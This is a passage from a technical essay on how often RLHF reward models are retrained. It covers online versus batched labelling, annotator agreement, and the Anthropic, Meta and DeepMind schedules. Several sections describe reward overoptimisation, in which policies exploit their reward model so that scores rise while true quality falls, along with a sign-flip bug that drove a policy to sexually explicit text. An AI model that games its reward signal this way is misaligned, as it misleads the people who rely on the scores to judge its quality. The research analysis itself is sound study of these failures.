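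Each retraining started from the original language model with a new, randomly initialised output layer, and made only one pass through all the labels collected so far, to prevent overfitting. Old and new labels had equal influence, unlike in the Atari experiments, which dropped the oldest labels. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, but they could not make it work with at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy.

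OpenAI retrained the reward model after a fixed number of new labels, but the number of episodes between retrainings grew during the run. In the example, the first half of the run brings in three-quarters of the new labels, so it contains about three-quarters of the retrainings. The policy changed much more often than the reward model. For summarisation, the policy trained on batches of 512 episodes, with about 3,900 batches in a run, or roughly 195 for each reward model.

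This design limits the damage from a bad batch of labels, because every later reward model averages those labels with all the others. The policy, however, kept its weights when the reward model changed, so a behavior it learned from an early reward model could last until a later one gave it a low score.

### Where online labels helped

Ziegler and colleagues compared online runs with offline runs, which used the same number of labels but only on outputs of the original model. For each comparison, three annotators decided by majority vote which model had done better on each of 1,024 texts.

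| Task | Labels for each model | Online model preferred | Offline model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. The researchers suggest this may be because these tasks need so little data. On these tasks, offline models trained on 20,000 labels were barely better than those trained on 5,000. For summaries, the online models won on both datasets. The paper's introduction gives their win rate on Reddit as 71%, but its detailed results give 64%.

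The sample of texts is large enough to rule out chance in the choice of articles, but results also vary between training runs. On Reddit, annotators preferred the online model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. If doubling the labels can seem to make a model that much worse, a lead of 14 or 15 points over an even split is suggestive at best. Online training raised ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, by three points for news and hardly at all for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gain for news may be largely noise.

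OpenAI's public code covers only the offline version. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) set out to reproduce the 2019 results from that code and deals with the style tasks, so it does not test the gain from the online version in summarisation.

The human comparisons have another weakness. Annotators preferred the online model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the researchers disagreed. The model had learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Copying did keep summaries truthful. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original model. But annotators can check for copying very quickly, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes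 their choices partly to this shortcut.

Annotators from the same company also judged the online model against the offline one, so some of the online model's lead may come from fitting their shortcut more closely. The shortcut is a systematic error, so fresh labels would contain it too.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In the same project, a bug produced a training signal that was reversed and not merely noisy. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, because a reversed total reward also pays the policy for drifting away from natural language. But the bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the penalty ended up working normally. In effect, the policy was maximising

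$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Training therefore pushed the policy toward fluent text that the reward model scored as low as possible. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

Random flips only shrink the gap between two scores, from 1 to 0.37 in the earlier example. Reversing the sign changes the gap to −1. For the policy, this is like a flip rate of 1, whereas random flips already remove all information at a rate of one half.

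Better labels make this kind of fault worse, because they improve the reward model's estimate of which text is bad, and the policy then produces such text more reliably. Retraining the reward model more often would not have helped, because its scores were right and the code reversed them afterwards.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Annotators could have noticed it sooner, but they could only pick the best of four outputs and had no way to report that all four were unacceptable. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any annotator stop a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line. Their account of the incident is anecdotal and includes no measurements.

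### Why OpenAI gave up continuous labelling

Several annotators answered 5% of the questions, which allowed Ziegler and colleagues to estimate agreement. Two annotators picked the same output out of four 38% of the time for positive continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries. Random answers would agree 25% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 62% and 61% of the time. (The main text attributes the 38% and 46% to researchers paired with annotators, but the appendix attributes them to pairs of annotators and gives 44% and 38% for the mixed pairs.)

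If an annotator either recognises the best output or picks one of the four at random, agreement $A$ depends on the random share as follows:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}(1-q)^2$$

This gives a q of 58% for positive continuations and 47% for Reddit summaries. The estimate is rough, like the earlier ones from agreement, and even the researchers' own agreement implies a q of about 30%. Still, more than half of the labels for positive continuations may have been no better than random. OpenAI trained an offline model on 5,000 of these labels, and annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

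These agreement figures come from outputs of the original model, so they do not show whether labels got worse during a run. The only evidence on that is the researchers' own account. OpenAI reports that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy produced the outputs. Scale checked its workers with hidden test questions, but these used the original model's outputs and became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often learned that quality had fallen only after a run had ended.

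Interleaving labelling with training was also awkward to engineer. A bug in any part broke the whole system, and researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality was the main limit on their results and that collecting labels online lowered that quality. They did not test this by comparing fast labels with slow ones. Their offline runs don't provide that comparison either, because Scale collected those labels under the same demand for a quick turnaround.

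Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches as a middle ground. Annotators would label a batch of outputs from the original model, and the researchers would train a reward model on the labels, freeze it and train the policy against it. The next batch would come from the new policy. Annotators could take much longer over each batch, and the researchers could still retrain the reward model from scratch on every label so far. In support, they cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues, in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

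### Four reward models in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They call their method "offline", but unlike in the offline runs of 2019, later batches included outputs of newer policies. Over the project they trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected by then. The following totals are sums of the counts they list for each kind of comparison.

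| Generation of reward model | New labels | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 |

The batches followed no systematic plan, and Stiennon and colleagues think a simpler procedure would probably have worked as well. Only about 23% of the final labels involved an output from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others compared summaries written by people and by models that had only learned to imitate them. Each new policy also started from one of these imitation models, so its weights did not carry over mistakes that an earlier policy had learned from a poor reward model.

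The slower pace left time for quality control. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors, paid by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of summaries and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities. Between 10% and 20% of their questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare annotators. The researchers also answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest workers.

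They also checked whether the annotators' standards drifted. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, an imitation model and the human-written summaries, so a change in annotators' preference between them would probably have meant that their standards had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant.

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Over the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72%. With two options, 72% agreement implies a q of about 34%, compared with 47% for Reddit summaries in 2019. The labels had probably improved, although the new project also used shorter summaries and a more carefully filtered set of posts.

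Agreement depended heavily on which policy produced the summaries. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing an imitation model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. The implied share of random labels roughly doubles, from 23% to 45%. On-policy data describe what the policy now does, but they may contain more near-ties, so they are not better in every respect.

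More labels still helped, even when they were noisy. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Discarding labels that annotators had marked as low-confidence made the reward model less accurate. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

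Annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later used public models to reproduce the finding that summary quality improves with model size. These results show that batches can work, but not how much batching contributed, because Stiennon and colleagues also changed the size of the models, the management of annotators and parts of the training algorithm.

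Freezing the reward model while the policy trains has its own risk, called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against the third-generation reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked annotators to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually people preferred the summaries with lower scores. The next batch of labels included 8,293 comparisons between pairs of summaries from two of the policies trained against that reward model, and these were used to train the fourth generation.

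## Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta, and a simulation of repeated retraining

OpenAI collected its later batches at irregular intervals and never compared schedules. Anthropic and Meta then collected labels and retrained roughly weekly, and both reported that their models kept improving. But the labels became newer and more numerous at the same time, and the annotators may have improved too. Later researchers simulated the cycle so they could change one thing at a time.

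### Five weeks of updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic collected the labels in three stages.

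| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness labels | Harmfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, which behaved like a language model prompted with examples of good dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several answers (usually 16) from the starting model, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

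In each online round, the researchers put their best policy in the chat interface, often alongside other versions. They included the other versions because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so a single policy would have given the crowdworkers less to compare. They then trained new reward models on the new labels and all the old ones, and trained new policies, starting again from the original model.

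The online stage produced about 4,400 labels a week, and Anthropic already had about 140,000. One week therefore added only about 3% to the reward model's training data, so a week of careless labelling could do little damage. The new labels could still matter if they covered answers that the old labels gave almost no information about.

Bai and colleagues suspected a similar gap among high-scoring answers. The reward model was less accurate at predicting which of two answers people would choose when both had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to be close in quality. Labeling a better policy's answers can fix the shortage of examples, but not the other two problems. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out labels from the base stage, 70% from the rejection-sampling stage and 67% from the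 online stage. Together with the lower agreement OpenAI found on samples from a trained policy, this suggests that the freshest labels are also among the noisiest.

Bai and colleagues also tested how long a policy could train before it began to exploit its reward model. They split the labels from the first two stages in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimisation. The researchers warn that the two reward models may share weaknesses, in which case this test would detect overoptimisation too late or not at all.

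The KL penalty did little to limit the policy's drift. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. Anthropic therefore depended almost entirely on keeping the reward model accurate.

### Noisy raters and shared mistakes

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which is the basis for the earlier estimate that about half of these labels were random. Anthropic checked how well workers wrote rather than selecting them by agreement, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. When the researchers first chose which workers to keep, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so the labels may have reflected a few people's tastes.

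The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because training averages out individual workers' lapses. The margin of error was about five points, so the sample was too small for such a slight difference to be reliable. Still, a reward model is useful even if it only matches the workers whose noisy labels it was trained on.

Averaging did not remove the mistakes that workers shared. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, and Anthropic did not expect them to check many facts.

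The instructions caused another problem. Workers picked the more harmful answer when they tried to provoke the model, so the conversations moved towards bad answers and the labels contained little information about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. More labels of the same kind would not have supplied examples of good replies. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attribute to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to ask workers for the best answer in future.

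### A comparison with equal numbers of labels

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on labels from the first two stages. But the online policies were also trained on about 20% more labels and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more policies with identical settings, for helpfulness only. One used the 44,000 base labels, and the other used about 15,000 labels from each of the three stages, so the totals were roughly equal. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

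The number of labels cannot explain this result. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, and another third came from rejection sampling, which did not require weekly retraining, so the improvement might have come from either. The base labels were also the oldest, and Bai and colleagues think crowdworker quality probably rose during the project. The comparison also had only one training run on each side.

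The experiment is good evidence that labels on better answers can be more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers. It did not compare weekly updates with daily or monthly ones.

### Weekly batches at Meta

Meta collected far more labels for the chat models it released the following year. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced them, reports about 1.4 million comparisons from Meta's own annotation, collected in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model and had to choose one. They also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure.

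Meta kept this information when it trained the reward models, of which it had one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta subtracted a margin, $m$, from the difference in scores in the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If the winner already leads by 1 point, the gradient pushing the scores apart has a size of 0.27 with no margin and 0.5 with a margin of 1. Near-ties therefore have less influence than clear preferences, which should reduce the effect of random choices on close pairs. Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on clearly different answers.

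Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before training a new version, it collected labels on the latest versions' answers to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's answers changed.

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the new version to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. Meta later added PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. According to *Llama 2*, each new version started again from the base model's weights, so earlier versions affected it only through the answers it imitated.

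Meta trained the V3 policy only on answers that V2 had written, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. Training on only the newest answers can evidently make a model lose some skills, even when those answers score better overall.

### Reward-model accuracy as the batches accumulated

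Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection of labels and tested them on a pooled set, with 1,000 labels held out from each batch. Accuracy generally rose with more data and with larger models, and it had not levelled off by the end. A reward model from the early batches is trained on fewer labels, and on none for the later policies' answers, so we cannot tell from its lower accuracy on the pooled test which disadvantage matters more.

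The final helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of the held-out helpfulness labels. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. The average is low partly because the test labels contain errors too. If 20% of them were reversed at random, a perfect reward model would score 80%, and a score of 63.2% would mean the model picked the better answer 72% of the time.

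Meta used its reward models to choose between candidate policies, then had people evaluate major versions. By the reward models' scores, the policy overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. When GPT-4 was the judge, the lead was smaller, although the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters put the largest model about level with ChatGPT, with 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses. They judged a different set of prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the lead was largest with the reward models and smallest with people, as one would expect if the policy had become somewhat better at getting high scores from its reward models than at satisfying people.

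Meta checked for such a divergence by scoring the policies with another reward model, trained on a range of public datasets. It found none and suggested that repeated updates might have helped to prevent one, but it did not train a policy without those updates for comparison.

### What the two projects could not separate

These systems are old, and their schedules are not evidence of how Anthropic or Meta trains models today. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes Meta's next generation, Llama 3, as still trained in repeated stages, but with DPO instead of PPO.

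Each later reward model at Anthropic and Meta was trained on more labels than the one before, including some for newer answers, and its annotators may have had more practice. Anthropic's comparison controlled only for the number of labels. Meta did not isolate any of these factors, and it also changed how it trained the policy between versions. Any of these differences could explain a steady improvement from one version to the next.

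Neither company varied the weekly interval, so neither project gives evidence that it was the best one for learning. A week was practical for collecting labels from people. Labelling may have determined the interval at Meta, since PPO training could fit easily into a week. A PPO run took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each on the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours in total.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

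Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. (This is not the Wolf who led the eye-movement study.) They used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and tools for testing methods that learn from feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

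In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preference labels. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds of every method with eight random seeds, except for one configuration with four seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the current reward model and the gold model, to see when the reward model's score stopped matching quality as measured by the gold model.

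In the first round, the policy overoptimised badly. Its gold score rose at first but turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, 200 nats means the new policy makes each token about 2.2 times as likely as the original model did, on a geometric average. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, because 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. Most developers use a stronger penalty, so the simulation shows overoptimisation when the penalty barely constrains the policy.

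After each round, the researchers had to make three choices.

| Choice | Options they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the reward model | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Which reward model scores the policy | The latest, an average of all scores, the lowest of all scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
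| Where the policy starts | The original model, the last policy, or a point between earlier weights | The original model was most robust |

### Keeping the old labels

By the fourth round, one reward model was trained on all 4,000 labels, one on the 1,000 from the latest round, and one on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all four rounds. Training on all the labels produced policies with clearly higher gold scores, especially when the KL divergence was between 50 and 200 nats. The advantage was already visible in the second round.

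The two methods with 1,000 labels performed similarly, with the mixed sample slightly ahead. At this size, replacing three-quarters of the newest labels with older ones did no visible harm, but discarding labels did. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of keeping every label to the larger dataset, which other research had already linked to less overoptimisation. All the methods required the same 4,000 labels to be collected by the fourth round, so keeping them all needed no extra labelling. However, the reward model took longer to train, in proportion to the number of rounds.

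Every method, including keeping all the labels, collected new labels on the latest policy's answers, so the results do not show that fresh labels are unnecessary. All the methods avoided the first round's collapse. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from collecting labels in rounds, because the experiment did not include a policy trained against a reward model that used 4,000 labels on the original model's answers.

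Combining old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping old labels when the reward models were small. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of all the reward models gave no significant gain over using the latest one, and neither did averaging their weights, except at moderate KL divergence. With 160 million parameters, policies trained on the average score or the lowest score did much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the method that kept all labels. But these methods have to run every old reward model during policy training, which takes extra memory and time.

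### Restarting the policy

Anthropic and Meta restarted their policies from an earlier model, and the simulation supports that decision. Policies that restarted from the original model in every round were the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A policy that used the same sampling of labels but started afresh each time improved in every round.

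More accurate scores from a retrained reward model were not enough to fix these policies. Long optimisation had made their answers less varied, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces. If all the samples are bad in the same way, even an accurate reward model will give them similar scores. Any system that updates one policy continuously faces this risk, as OpenAI's did in 2019 when it replaced the reward model during a run.

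A compromise is to start each round part of the way towards the last policy. If $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ are the weights at the start of the previous round and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the weights at its end, the next round starts from

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the policy continues from where it left off, and with $\eta = 0.5$ it keeps half of the change. Policies trained this way improved steadily on average, and improved more with the larger reward model. But the method could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most, and none of its results beat a full restart. A full restart, though, discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, which limits how far the policy can go before the next restart.

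### Why the gains shrank

Most methods improved only slightly after the third round, because each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores and left less to correct. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whichever method the researchers chose. Even in the later rounds, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged again from that of the gold scores when the policy moved far from the original model.

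Wolf and colleagues describe what it would mean for the process to settle down. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's weights, and let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and answers that results when a policy optimises against that reward model. The reward model is stable if

$$\phi = \arg\min_{\phi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\left[\ell(x,y;\phi')\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. In words, someone could train a policy against the reward model, collect labels on the new answers and retrain, and would end up with the same reward model. More rounds would then be pointless.

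A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining approaches such a point if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in the scores can give a very different kind of answer the highest score. Repeated rounds may still work well, but they are not guaranteed to settle down, even with more frequent retraining.

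### How the simulated labels differ from human ones

The gold reward model gives an answer the same score every time, whereas human annotators can get tired, misread the prompt or change their standards between rounds. Wolf and colleagues describe no added label noise, so their experiment separates the effect of changing outputs from the effect of human error.

Label noise would probably strengthen the case for keeping old labels. It might also make later rounds less useful, because people, unlike the gold model, often rank nearly tied answers inconsistently.

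Wolf and colleagues also used the gold model to evaluate the final results. If it scores long answers too highly, for example, a policy that learns to write long answers will appear to improve, and the simulation has no human judges to catch the error. They could therefore measure how well the small reward models copied the gold model, but not how far the gold model was from human preferences. Their models were also more than a hundred times smaller than Anthropic's assistant, so the point at which gains shrink may differ in larger systems.

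### Retraining without new labels

All these projects collected new labels when they retrained the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues separated the two by retraining the reward model repeatedly on the same labels, giving more weight to labels for answers that resemble the current policy's.

They argue that a reward model is usually too simple to reproduce human judgement on every possible answer, so training finds the best compromise for the answers in the dataset, which came from the original policy. As the policy changes, a different compromise becomes best. Even an unlimited number of labels on the original policy's answers would only help the reward model find the best compromise for those answers.

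A technique called importance weighting can correct for this. Each label counts in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is to produce that pair of answers than the original policy was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w|x)\;\pi_i(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\;\pi_1(y_l|x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the label has a weight of 1.5. On average, the weighted dataset behaves like a set of labels on the current policy's answers.

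As the policy drifts, the weights become extreme and a few labels can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. Part of this limit is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $N$ is the number of labels, so if drift doubles $W$, it takes four times as many labels to keep that part the same. Noise in the human labels would make the problem worse, because a mistaken label does more damage when it has a large weight.

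In practice, the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a trillion times less likely under the current policy still counted about 97% as much as one whose probability had not changed. The correction is gentle, but raw weights for whole answers can be far more extreme than one in a trillion.

The method was tested on Reddit summaries and short chatbot instructions. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs, always preferring the higher-scoring answer, so these labels contained no random errors either. The policy trained on 100,000 of its own outputs, the reward model was retrained on the old labels, and the cycle repeated. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 71.4% after one retraining and 73.6% after two, averaged over three seeds. Retraining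 also improved results when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and the judgements.

The new reward model accounted for only part of this gain. At each retraining, the researchers also moved the KL penalty's reference point from the original policy to the latest one and reset part of the PPO algorithm. They tested these changes separately on the summaries, with one seed each.

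| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with part of the algorithm reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model. The full method was only 1.1 points better with one retraining, which is less than the usual variation between seeds, and 4.2 points better with two. Retraining on old labels therefore seems to help, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary PPO suggests. Further retrainings raised the win rate to 74.4% and then 74.9%, so the gains shrank here too.

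Ackermann and colleagues got higher gold scores when the policy trained on 100,000 outputs between retrainings than when they retrained more often. The labels had no noise, so noise cannot explain the difference. They suspect the cause is the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict the reward an answer will receive. They reset it whenever the reward model changed, and it was inaccurate until the policy had trained on about 20,000 more outputs. With very short intervals, much of the policy's training relies on poor predictions. A shorter interval could still be better early on if total policy training is limited.

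This drawback depends on how a system updates. A method that changes the reward model slightly and keeps the rest of the algorithm running could update much more often. Google DeepMind later did this after every 64 comparisons.

Reweighting cannot fully replace new labels. If the policy starts producing a kind of answer that is absent from the old dataset, reweighting that dataset cannot show what people think of it. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an existing method that samples new answers from the current policy and labels them automatically, based on how many of the answers agree with one another. On the summaries, new answers were of little use without reliable labels. The method's average win rate there was 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, although it varied widely between seeds.

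## Google DeepMind's test of updating after every 64 comparisons

Anthropic and Meta trained new reward models about once a week, and training new ones after every few dozen labels would take far too much computing. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead kept one reward model and one policy for a whole run and adjusted both slightly after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best method produced a policy that matched one trained in a single round on 200,000. That method also chose which pairs of answers to label, so frequent updates explain only part of its advantage.

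In earlier work at Google DeepMind, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that methods that sample from the current policy clearly outperformed those that train on a fixed dataset. The fixed datasets might have covered too few kinds of answer or contained poor answers, but neither problem explained the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good answers. The study did not establish how often the policy should be updated.

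### Four ways to use the same labels

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family that had been trained to imitate good answers but not on preferences. They replaced human annotators with a gold reward model, which was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as coding, science and summarisation, and collected one label per prompt. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

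They compared four methods.

| Method | Answers that receive labels | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | Trains once on all labels | Trains once against the finished reward model |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, renewed every 25,600 labels | Starts again each round and trains on all labels so far | Starts again from the original model each round |
| Online | The current policy's, renewed every 64 labels | Changes slightly after each batch | Changes slightly after each batch |
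| Online with chosen pairs | As above, but the pair whose label should be most informative | As above, with an added estimate of its own uncertainty | As above |

With 200,000 labels, the periodic method can complete seven full rounds, whereas the online methods update 3,125 times. If the periodic method retrained on all the labels collected so far after every batch of 64, its reward models would process 1 + 2 + … + 3,125 batches, or about 4.9 million. That is over 1,500 times as many as the online method processes, so updating at very short intervals requires making small adjustments to an existing model.

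### What happens after each batch

The plain online method repeats the following steps.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the gold model compares two randomly chosen answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 labels.
3. The policy takes a step on the same prompts. For each prompt it uses the labelled pair, plus the answers with the highest and lowest scores from the updated reward model.
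4. The policy takes another step on 64 new prompts, for which it again writes 16 answers each. This time it has no labels and relies entirely on the reward model's scores.

The reward model's update is an ordinary gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. The training program sums the gradients over the batch and caps the size of the total, which limits how far one bad batch can move the model.

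The policy's rule has two parts:

$$\Delta\theta = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \pi_{\bar\theta}(Y_\ell)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(Y_\ell)}{\pi_\theta(Y_\ell)}$$

In the first part, $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$, and $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y)$ is the change that makes the policy more likely to write $Y$. If $p$ is 0.8, the reinforcement signal for $Y$ is +0.3. The program also processes every pair in reverse order, which gives $Y'$ a signal of −0.3. Near-ties produce signals close to zero. Every signal stays between −0.5 and +0.5, so an answer with a very high score cannot dominate the update.

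The policy never uses a label directly. Suppose the reward model estimates $p$ at 0.8 and the label is reversed. The reward model lowers its estimate slightly, and the policy still receives a signal of nearly +0.3. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy from the labels without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on offline training but fell far short of the online method. A reward model can combine evidence from thousands of earlier labels, and it can score answers that nobody has compared, which the fourth step requires.

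The second part of the rule holds the policy near an anchor, a copy of the policy with weights $\bar\theta$. For each token $Y_\ell$ of the answer, it raises the policy's probability in proportion to the probability that the anchor gives the same token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The anchor itself moves:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

This gives more weight to recent versions of the policy. If $\eta$ were 0.99, for example, the newest version would contribute 1% of the anchor, and the version from 69 batches earlier would contribute half as much. The moving anchor limits how fast the policy drifts but, unlike a fixed reference, does not limit how far it can eventually drift.

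Ackermann and colleagues got most of their improvement from moving the reference point, so the reference point may matter a great deal in Google DeepMind's test too. But the offline and periodic methods in that test used the same rule for it as the online methods, so the reference point cannot by itself explain why the online methods did better.

### Preventing a collapse

With earlier online methods, win rates rose for a while and then fell sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". The gold model measured these win rates, so the answers had become worse by its standard. This happened even though the policies received new labels on their own latest answers throughout. The result fits the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which policies that continued from their previous weights could not recover from overoptimisation even with a better reward model. A moving anchor offers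 little protection against a slow decline because it declines along with the policy.

There are two obvious remedies. A developer can save copies of the policy during training and go back to one from before the collapse, but this gives up whatever later labels could have taught it. A lower learning rate postpones the collapse but also slows down learning. Asghari and colleagues tried both, and both led to lower win rates than their own solution, which was to add a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to every reinforcement signal. They call it an "affirmative nudge". (It has nothing to do with the flip rate, ε.)

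With $p = 0.7$, the two answers normally receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. A constant of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, would change these to +0.25 and −0.15. Adding up the terms for a pair in both orders shows what the constant does:

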